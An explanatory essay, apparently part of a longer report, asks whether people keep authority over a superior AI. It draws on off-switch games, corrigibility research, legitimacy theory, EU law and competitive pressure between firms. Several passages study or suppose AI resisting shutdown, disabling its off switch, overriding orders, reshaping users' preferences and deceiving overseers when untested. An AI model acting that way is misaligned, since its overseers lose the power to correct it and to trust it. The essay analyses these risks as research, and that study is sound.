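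If the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer to the person only if she is wrong less often than its own best guess would be. In every row, the robot's only goal is to satisfy her wishes. Yet in the last row it has reason to bypass her unless she errs less than once in a thousand decisions, so her role in the game comes from knowing something the robot doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch if the person always chooses what is best for her. They also model people who make more mistakes when less is at stake. In that model, someone who errs 1% of the time on a decision worth ±10 errs 39% of the time on one worth ±1. A robot that is 90% sure of the right choice should therefore consult her about the first decision but not the second. Nor should a robot consult everyone. For example, they argue that it would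 be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler whom a self-driving car is taking to preschool.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this also makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. When the robot is 99% confident, asking even a person who never errs adds only 0.1 to a decision worth 10, so the robot shouldn't ask if the person's time and the delay outweigh that gain.

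The robot may have other ways to learn what she wants. Suppose it could disable the switch, study her correspondence, and find out with 99% accuracy whether the action is good. By the same formula, doing so would be worth 6 − 10 × 0.01 = 5.9, compared with 5.5 for deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and a superior AI might usually have such alternatives.

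### When should a robot disobey?

People's orders don't always express what they want. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, gives the example of a parent who says they don't want to see anything on the floor and comes back to find the toys piled on the bed. A robot that works out what the person wants could do better than one that simply obeys.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that estimates a person's preferences from her orders and acts on its best estimate. The paper proves that if she sometimes gives poor orders and the robot has a correct model of how she behaves, it does better on average than a robot that always obeys. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If 70% of her orders are best for her, it ends up obeying about 70% of them. The less rational she is, the more the robot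 eventually gains from disobedience, though it also takes longer to learn from her.

A robot can go badly wrong if its model of what people want leaves something out. Suppose an AI travel agent assumes that people care only about price and comfort. A client tells it to book the more expensive and less comfortable of two hotels because it is near her sick mother. No weighting of price and comfort makes that order sensible, so the AI overrides it, even if it is the first order she has ever given. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out considerations obeyed too little, while those whose models included irrelevant extra ones obeyed more. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, although in the long run they want robots to decide intelligently when to obey.

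*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors of this kind can also remove a robot's reason to follow a shutdown command. Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified component instead of the AI's entire model of human values.

The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem by imagining an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. It might ask people about the colour, but it would never ask whether they want paperclips. If they tried to switch it off, it could expect to better satisfy what it believes are their preferences by staying on and studying them further.

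A defender of the approach can correctly answer that the fault lies in the AI's starting assumptions. If those had included people's real preferences, a well-informed AI would refuse to be switched off only when switching it off was bad for people. But people want an off switch mainly in case the starting assumptions are wrong.

### What the person knows and what the AI knows

In the original game, the person knows all she needs to know about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an AI has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only she knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. The table gives the value of running the code in each of the four cases, which are equally likely.

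| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks the human, her best policy is to approve only when she has the new version, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. So the AI sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goal.

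Garber and colleagues prove that an AI has no need to defer to a person if it observes everything the person observes, and that it can always defer if the person observes everything the AI observes. Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. A superior AI would probably know more than people about almost everything except their wishes, so its reason to defer would shrink as it learned what they wanted.

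*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further doubts. An AI that gives special weight to the worst case might avoid learning what people prefer, because the information could mislead it. It might also misunderstand their answers. In one example, an assistant called Rob thinks a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. That small advantage disappears if Rob has more than about a 1.2% chance of misreading her answer, whether yes or no.

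All these results concern an AI that defers because deferring helps it achieve its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward for an agent to maximise can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. A designer who wants an AI to accept correction even when it is sure it knows better would have to build that in as a separate requirement. The person's role would then depend on the designer's decision rather than on the person's knowledge.

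### How well does AI predict what people want?

AI already predicts some shared human attitudes better than nearly any individual can. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate actions such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus are. They asked AI models to predict the average rating in each of 555 situations. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than every participant, and GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of them.

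The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because its task was to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. GPT-4.5 also made some strange mistakes, such as predicting a rating of 3.0 out of 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. As in other tests, different models tended to make the same errors.

Similar results exist for moral questions. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), AI models typically ranked among the top quarter of human annotators at recognising moral values in text. But *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) finds that models can judge whistleblowers much as people do while attributing different motives to them. An AI that reaches the right verdict for different reasons may reach the wrong one in a new case.

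Predicting what a particular person thinks is much harder. The best-known success is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in which AI agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans answered survey questions as those people would. The agents scored 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this score is relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a score of 85% means the agent gets 68% right. Agents given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale.

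In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with 19 new studies and 164 questions or other measures. They gave an AI model more than 500 of each person's earlier answers and had it predict that person's new ones. An accuracy of 1 means a perfect match, and on a seven-point scale each point of error lowers accuracy by about 0.17.

| What the AI knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
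|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No AI, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people generally answer. The 500 answers added almost no accuracy beyond what the demographic facts provided, although they helped somewhat in telling one person from another.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that simulated people can reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differs from the average. They point out that shuffling the predictions at random among participants would leave the averages right. Recent models do fairly well at the group level. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the direction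 of differences between groups right 82.9% of the time, and a model built for the purpose did so 84.3% of the time.

So individuals still seem to know their own wishes better than AI does, which supports Smith's claim for now. The evidence is less favorable to people who oversee AI on behalf of others. An official who approves an AI's decisions for the public has to estimate what the public finds acceptable, and GPT-4.5 was already better at that than almost anyone when it came to everyday manners. The interview study also suggests that telling an AI what one wants may not take long, and two hours of interviews is far too little work to live on.

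### Wishes that change when AI asks

So far the person's wishes have been fixed, and the AI has only had to discover them. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose Rob's bookings please Alice 70% of the time. Rob could raise this to 90% by learning her tastes, or by gradually persuading her to like the big chain hotels that always have rooms. The record of satisfied requests would look the same in both cases.

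Even if human wishes define success, we can't tell which of these is better without deciding whether Alice's old wishes or her new ones count. An AI that can influence people's wishes can partly choose the standard by which they judge it. This is a serious weakness in the value-grounding argument, and it gets worse as AI becomes more persuasive.

The experiments on prediction don't measure this effect, since they compare an AI's guesses with answers people gave independently. Training AI on users' reactions could produce it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that such training could favour AI that keeps users tired or dependent, and they want developers to compare approval ratings with independent measures of how good the oversight is. They also note that developers increasingly replace human ratings with AI ones, which makes human feedback a less reliable corrective.

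### Predicting a committee instead of asking it

Bridgers and her critic discuss whether AI could learn human values without people to rate its behaviour. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose having carefully chosen people answer and debate a series of questions. An AI would turn their answers into a draft constitution for itself and show how the constitution would apply in various situations. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could object where their criticisms contradicted one another.

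The critic, a commenter named Charlie, replies that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI can predict its verdict. The AI could use that prediction as feedback before each important decision, and if the prediction is accurate, the committee need not meet. Charlie adds that real people are easier to manipulate than a prediction inside the AI's own reasoning. He also doubts that better deliberation would reveal people's true values, because their conclusions depend on things like what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments.

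Bridgers asks how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. She argues that people would have to keep checking what the AI had learned, because values change and an AI might behave differently once it was no longer being tested. She accepts that human input could be more limited if the AI passed these checks.

Her answer is persuasive, but it leaves people only a small role. Suppose the AI predicts what a committee would decide in 10,000 cases, and the committee then decides 300 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the predictions. If all 300 match, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the predictions are wrong. The committee has then decided 3% of the cases, and the AI has decided the other 9,700 alone.

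The test also can't be passed perfectly, because committees are inconsistent. If a committee would reach the same verdict twice only 90% of the time, and is equally unsure about every case, even the best possible predictor would match it only about 95% of the time. People couldn't easily tell whether the 5% of mismatches came from their own inconsistency or from an AI that had found the few decisions where it could safely deceive them.

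Checking an AI's predictions gives people control only if they can act on a bad result. A committee that finds 40 mismatches in 300 predictions has learned that the AI misunderstands the committee. To correct the AI, the members also need the power to retrain it or switch it off, and knowing what they want doesn't give them that power.

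## Do humans keep authority because only their decisions are legitimate?

In the legitimacy version of the argument, some decisions belong to people, no matter how well an AI could make them or predict what people would decide. Similarly, a judge keeps the right to rule even when the clerk knows the case better. This version doesn't depend on human ability, so it doesn't fail if people are slow to check an AI's work, miss errors or misjudge their own wishes.

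In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by commanding them. A state's commands are legitimate, in his sense, if the process that produced them makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. A state can lack both authority and legitimacy and still have enormous power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* adds de facto authority, which on most accounts a government has when people generally obey it and many of them believe, perhaps wrongly, that it has the right to rule. People might therefore have a right to govern a superior AI but be unable to enforce that right, or an AI might rule with general approval but no right to do so.

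### Why the expert isn't the boss

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out a common argument for rule by experts: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats reply that politics is a matter of taste, or that knowledge is spread evenly. Neither reply helps much against a superior AI, which by assumption judges better than anyone. Estlund instead rejects the claim that those who know should rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the move from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

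A surgeon's skill is a good reason to want her to operate, but her right to do so comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis. He proposes that a justification for ruling must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which excludes views that are, for example, crazy or vicious. Even if the Pope knew God's will, atheists who doubted this would be mistaken but not unreasonable, so Catholic doctrine could not justify coercing them.

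Estlund applied the point to economists in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with Bryan Caplan, an economist who trusted his profession's judgement over the voters'. Estlund argued that educated people might share some trait that distorts their moral views, as their race, class or sex has in the past. His argument required only that a reasonable citizen could suspect this. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us".

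That reply doesn't answer Estlund, because his case for democracy doesn't rest on numbers, or on fairness alone. A coin toss is also fair, and nobody thinks it could justify a tax. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately knows that a prisoner is innocent still has a duty not to release him, within limits, because a proper trial convicted him. The trial has this force partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict, even though a more accurate method might exist. On his view, democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures that all reasonable people could accept.

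Giving economists extra votes ranks some citizens above others, and Estlund doubts that any such ranking could be generally acceptable. This part of the argument is weaker against a superior AI, because putting it in charge ranks no citizen above another. But a company trained the AI, and a citizen who suspects that the company's views or interests shaped the AI's judgement is neither crazy nor vicious. As long as such doubts are reasonable, the AI's superior knowledge doesn't give it a right to rule.

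However, the argument doesn't require the boss to be human. If voters gave an AI the power to set water prices, under an arrangement that every reasonable person could accept, its prices might bind people just as a verdict does. Estlund's theory gives people a strong claim to decide whether to hand over authority, but it doesn't imply that they should keep it.

### When obeying helps people do what they should

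Ability does matter in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which he revisits in *The Problem of Authority*. Under this conception, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out themselves. For instance, people already have reason to contribute their fair share to public services, and a good tax office works out and collects that share, which they couldn't easily do alone.

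On this view, an order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh. Someone who overrules a more accurate authority whenever she disagrees with it gains nothing from its accuracy. She therefore does best to follow its orders even when they turn out to be wrong, though Raz allows exceptions for clear mistakes.

Whether a human authority passes the test depends on who is being asked to defer. A pharmacist, for example, may have no reason to defer to a health agency about medicines. Judged on ability alone, a superior AI would pass the test for everyone.

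Under Raz's second condition, better judgement gives no authority on matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) illustrates the condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who doesn't care about slides loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. Whom to marry, however, is an obvious example of something people should decide for themselves. If a people's choice of its own laws is another, then on Raz's theory an AI would have no authority to make those laws, even if it would make better ones. Placani points out that people may have no common scale on which to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves.

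As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theory gives people a duty to obey, but they don't owe that duty to the authority, and the theory doesn't establish a fundamental right to rule. People who ignored a superior AI's advice about a flood might wrong the neighbours who drowned, but not the AI.

The harder condition is that people must be able to know that an authority passes the test. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, accepts that people can know this about central banks. Legislators have economists on their staff, and they can see whether inflation is near its target. To judge a superior AI, people would have to compare its results with what would have happened otherwise, in a world that its decisions had changed.

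How hard it is to tell whether an AI decides better than people depends largely on the type of decision. Suppose a government's major decisions turn out well 60% of the time and an AI's would do so 70% of the time. By a standard statistical calculation, observers would need about 350 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital reads that many scans in a few days, but a country rarely reforms its pension system. A superior AI could also anticipate how people will measure its success and work towards the measure. Rost adds that people might need the AI's own abilities to tell whether a measure still reflects what they care about.

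Raz's theory thus gives fairly good support for obeying a superior AI on questions that come up often and where the results soon show which answer was right. It gives much weaker support for letting an AI choose a country's constitution, even if the AI would choose better.

### Decisions that people can't follow

*The threat of algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) models its argument on Estlund's worry about rule by experts. "Algocracy" is Danaher's word for government by algorithm, and the threat is that public decisions will come from processes people can neither understand nor take part in. People could resist and give up whatever the algorithms do better, or they could accommodate the algorithms by finding ways to stay involved, perhaps by enhancing their own mental abilities. Danaher expects neither response to succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions, a conclusion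 he calls somewhat pessimistic.

People can vote in a referendum on a question that few of them understand, and they can understand a dictator's clearly explained decree without having had any part in it. A good AI tutor might help the voters understand the question while leaving the dictator's subjects without a say.

Rost distinguishes opaque decisions, where people lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensible ones, where people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and whose developer kept its workings secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, but only as advice and with written warnings about its limits. This compromise was workable because judges had little to lose by disagreeing with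 COMPAS, which later research found no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information. If a superior AI gave the advice, a judge who departed from it would usually make the sentence worse, and a judge who always followed it would only be approving the AI's decisions.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people are entitled to ask not only whether a decision was right, but also whether it came about in the proper way and whether the right body made it. An AI that could show its decision was right would answer only the first question, though people might still accept the decision without being able to follow it. A retired policewoman who correctly works out that a car is illegally parked still can't fine its owner. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary without reasons that people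 can understand, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration.

Few citizens can follow a central bank's reasoning either, but other people can follow it for them, and there are several ways to hold the bank to account. It publishes its minutes, its governor answers to legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. If the minutes are obscure, the other two checks still work. Rost observes that these checks would fail together under a superior AI, because each needs somebody who can independently judge how well the AI is doing.

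The objection applies even to a benevolent AI. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Rost cites, holds that people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a gentle master, for example, is still unfree. By this standard, a benevolent AI dominates people unless they can effectively contest what it does. *Lecture I* (2024) asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to build such powerful systems in the first place.

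### Wanting a human judge

People can want a human to do something because they prefer it, as with a live concert, or because they think a human ought to do it, as many do about sentencing someone to prison. The preference can fade as the alternative improves, but the moral view is less likely to, at least if it doesn't depend on results. Some people hold that only a person can be held responsible for a prison sentence, and others that the accused deserve a judge who could also be put on trial.

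Acting on such a view means accepting more avoidable errors as AI gets better. Suppose human judges convict 20 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and an AI would convict one. Anyone who insists on human judges must defend 19 extra wrongful convictions. Someone who finds 19 acceptable but would give way at 100 still makes human authority depend partly on human ability.

Experiments on which decisions people accept suggest that they care about both results and procedure. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which laypeople rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the proceedings before the human judge as fairer when all else was equal. The gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough they expected the decision to be than with any distinctively human quality. It shrank when the AI gave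 the parties a hearing and a decision they could interpret.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge EU decisions made by politicians, by AI or by both together. Participants saw the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, as the most open to citizens. But they rated politicians working with AI no worse than politicians alone on the quality of the process and the results, and rated AI alone lower.

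Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found more persistent resistance in an earlier set of nine studies. People objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcome was good. Limiting the machine to advice or presenting it as more expert showed some promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

If people object to AI judges mainly because they expect them to be inaccurate, acceptance should rise as AI improves. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that some resistance would remain. These experiments don't settle the matter, because they all predate ChatGPT and none followed the same people as AI improved. They also measure de facto rather than legitimate authority. De facto authority still matters for control, because voters who come to trust AI judges can change the law that reserves judging for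 humans.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

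Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

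Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organizations might try to avoid it by adding an official who clicks "approve". European data protection authorities say this works only if the official has the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, even if the lender makes the final decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority as well as formal authority.

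The people the law puts in charge may not be able to do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that such policies require. Requiring it anyway can make things worse, because an agency may adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a human will catch its mistakes. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before submitting the plan for public approval.

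*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) builds on his criticism by comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims of companies that pollute. A proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would not have covered systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say that a human was involved in theirs. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it.

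Police forces face a version of the problem that gets worse as AI becomes more capable. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, contrast a program that only scores a suspect's risk with a general-purpose model that writes the whole assessment. An officer can add context to a score, but to find an error in the assessment, the officer has to know the right analysis already or work it out, which is the job the AI was supposed to take over. Relins and Birks therefore call human review incoherent for many of these tasks and want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is adequate evidence about how the models perform.

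"Incoherent" is slightly too strong. An officer can check a quotation in a summary against the witness's statement in seconds, without redoing the summary. But to find out what the summary left out, the officer has to read the whole statement. A supervisor may use that summary to decide whether a child is in danger, so a task that looks like paperwork can have serious consequences.

The overseer can also take the blame for an error, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was inattentive, but she had also been given a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours. Defenders of human authority often say that someone must be answerable for a decision, but a person in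 this position is answerable without having had much control.

How Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to a superior AI depends on how strictly courts read "effectively". Under a strict reading, companies can't lawfully use a high-risk system that nobody is able to oversee, so people keep control by not using it. Under a loose reading, companies can meet the requirement with an overseer who can stop the system but doesn't know when to.

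### The kings who reigned while others ruled

Legitimacy can justify giving people formal authority over a superior AI, but it can't give them real authority. One party can hold formal authority for a long time while another holds real authority. The Merovingian dynasty had ruled the Franks, in what is now mainly France and western Germany, since the fifth century. By the late seventh century, power had passed to the mayors of the palace, who were originally managers of the royal household. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, describes a king who still sat on his throne and received ambassadors, but gave them the answers he had been taught or even ordered to give.

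Einhard served the family that replaced the Merovingians, so he had reason to make them look ridiculous, and historians think some of the later kings had more influence than he admits. Their title certainly mattered. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne, and rival Franks had Grimoald killed. For decades afterwards the mayors took care to rule in a Merovingian's name. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel governed without a king for the rest of his life, but he never took the title himself. In 743 his sons made another Merovingian king.

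In 751 one of those sons, Pepin, took the throne. According to the Frankish royal annals, he had first asked the Pope whether it was right for the Franks to have kings without power. The Pope replied that it was better for the man who had the power to be called king. Pepin had the last Merovingian's long hair cut off and sent him to a monastery.

The kings' right to rule therefore delayed their removal by about a century. It protected them because other powerful Franks cared about it and could punish a mayor who ignored it. The early Roman Republic relied on similar pressure. Rost recounts how Cincinnatus, appointed dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. A dictator's term was limited to six months, and the people around him expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

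A superior AI might respect human authority for as long as people, or other AIs, could make it worse off for not doing so. The Merovingians lost that protection gradually, as the mayors gained control of the land and offices that rulers used to reward their followers. A government would be losing it in much the same way if it kept the right to overrule its AI while the AI came to run the ministries, the banks and the army's supplies.

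## Would competition push humans out of control anyway?

People could also lose control without any AI taking it from them, if companies and governments that let AI decide kept getting better results than those that didn't. AI Impacts sets out this argument in five steps. AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will give it most of the decisions where competence matters. It will also be able to make decisions that nobody gave it, by manipulating the situation. Once AI makes most decisions, people will no longer control the future, and a future they don't control will be bad by human standards.

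Driving is the model for this argument. When software drives better than people, a human driver becomes a disadvantage, and few people will drive. Lower cost or greater speed could have the same effect, so the argument can hold even if AI's judgement is no better than people's. AI Impacts quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that people will find it harder to directly control what happens when machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines.

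The main counterargument, that owning far superior software doesn't usually disempower people, is aimed at the fourth step. The number of decisions people make is a poor measure of their control. Suppose a pension fund's software makes a million trades a day, while its trustees make one decision a year, whether to keep the software. The trustees are still in control if they can tell how well the fund is doing and could manage without the software. But if every rival fund uses similar software, and giving it up would cost the fund's members a tenth of their savings, the trustees have no real choice but to keep it. Competition can therefore take away people's control even when the software does exactly what its owners want.

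### Two firms and a charge of 5

Suppose two firms sell the same AI service, and each decides whether to have people supervise the AI. Supervision is slow and expensive, but unsupervised AI has accidents that put customers off the service altogether. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B supervises | B skips supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **A supervises** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
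| **A skips supervision** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B supervises, A earns 14 by skipping and 10 by supervising. If B skips, A earns 7 by skipping and 4 by supervising. So A does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both supervised. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither firm is careless or short-sighted.

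A liability charge of 5 for skipping supervision reverses the result. A now earns 9 by skipping if B supervises and 2 if B skips, so supervising is better in both cases. Both firms supervise, and neither pays the charge. A charge of 3.5 would not be enough, because a firm whose rival supervised would still earn 10.5 by skipping, compared with 10 by supervising. The charge has to be more than 4 if the authorities catch every offence. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 40, which is nearly three times the most a firm can earn in a year, and a firm that went bankrupt would leave most of it unpaid.

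Firms that compete year after year can sometimes keep supervising their AI without a law requiring it. Suppose each firm supervises until it sees the other skip, and then skips forever. Skipping gains a firm 4 this year and costs it 3 in every later year, so it is worthwhile only if the firm values next year's profit at less than four-sevenths of this year's. Patient firms would keep supervising, but only if they could see what their rivals were doing. Retaliation would not deter a firm that expected one unsupervised year to put it permanently ahead.

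AI companies and their employees describe their situation in much the same terms. About 1,337 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement, reprinted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 467*, saying that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

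Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models connected to the internet during training on September 20, 2026, because of a fault in the network filters. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and says the pause made it less competitive.

Companies that agree to slow down together can run into legal trouble. Infobae reports that four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in September, six days after the companies' leaders publicly backed a slower pace. The subscribers alleged an agreement that would hold back improvements to products they pay for. A law that binds every firm avoids this problem and makes compliance easier to check. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company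 saw the original schedule.

Competition can also reward supervision. If supervising brought any firm customers or recruits worth an extra 5, both firms in the example would supervise even without a charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like this and calls it a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

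### Institutions that no longer need people

A charge works only while somebody is willing and able to enforce it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this willingness may fade. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can withhold something an institution needs have influence over it beyond their formal rights. As AI supplies more of what institutions need, people lose that influence, and a loss in one area can spread to others because economic power brings political power. Kulveit and colleagues stress that ordinary incentives are enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

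If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike that stops half of all paid work for a month costs it 40% of that month's revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes, and wage taxes supply only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs it 2.5%. The strikers have the same votes and constitution in both cases, but the government has much less reason to listen to them between elections.

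A rule that keeps people in a job could weaken for similar reasons. Suppose the AI in the two-firm example improves until it rarely has accidents, and two firms that both skip supervision earn 12 each instead of 7. The rule, which used to raise each firm's profit from 7 to 10, now lowers it from 12 to 10, so firms that once had a reason to support the rule have a reason to lobby against it. The old charge is also too small, because a firm whose rival skips would earn 7 by skipping and paying the charge, but only 4 by supervising. The charge would have to rise above 8 to make supervision the best choice whatever the rival does, at the same time as political support for it was shrinking.

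*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The two may conflict, because people who are losing jobs and influence keep their votes for a long time and can use them to tax AI, restrict it or block new data centres. A gradual decline gives them more time to do so than a sudden takeover would. But they have to notice the decline, which is difficult if their incomes are rising and every institution keeps its old name and procedures.

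Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident about regulation. They point out that companies have often raced to cut corners on safety, and that regulation ended these races in American steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. In each case companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and the race stopped once the law made the companies bear it. The charge of 5 works the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the market has rewarded caution in self-driving cars. Waymo was more careful than Uber and Cruise, and it is still in business, while the other two gave up their self-driving programmes after serious crashes.

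Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulation is already slowing AI. Agencies that predict crime or child abuse mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Where existing rules fall short, Narayanan and Kapoor expect new ones, like the trading curbs introduced after automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

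This history is good evidence that competition doesn't have to destroy safety. It is weaker evidence that people will keep a role, because those laws were meant to prevent accidents, whether or not people did the preventing. Since 2024 the European Union has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars, which takes a decision away from drivers who react too slowly. The circuit breakers that halt a falling stock market are also automatic, although the pause gives people time to think. If a superior AI is safer without supervision, a regulator who cares only about safety will eventually require people to stop supervising it.

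The precedents also come from countries whose governments could punish every competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and rival armies have no common regulator.

### Military targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

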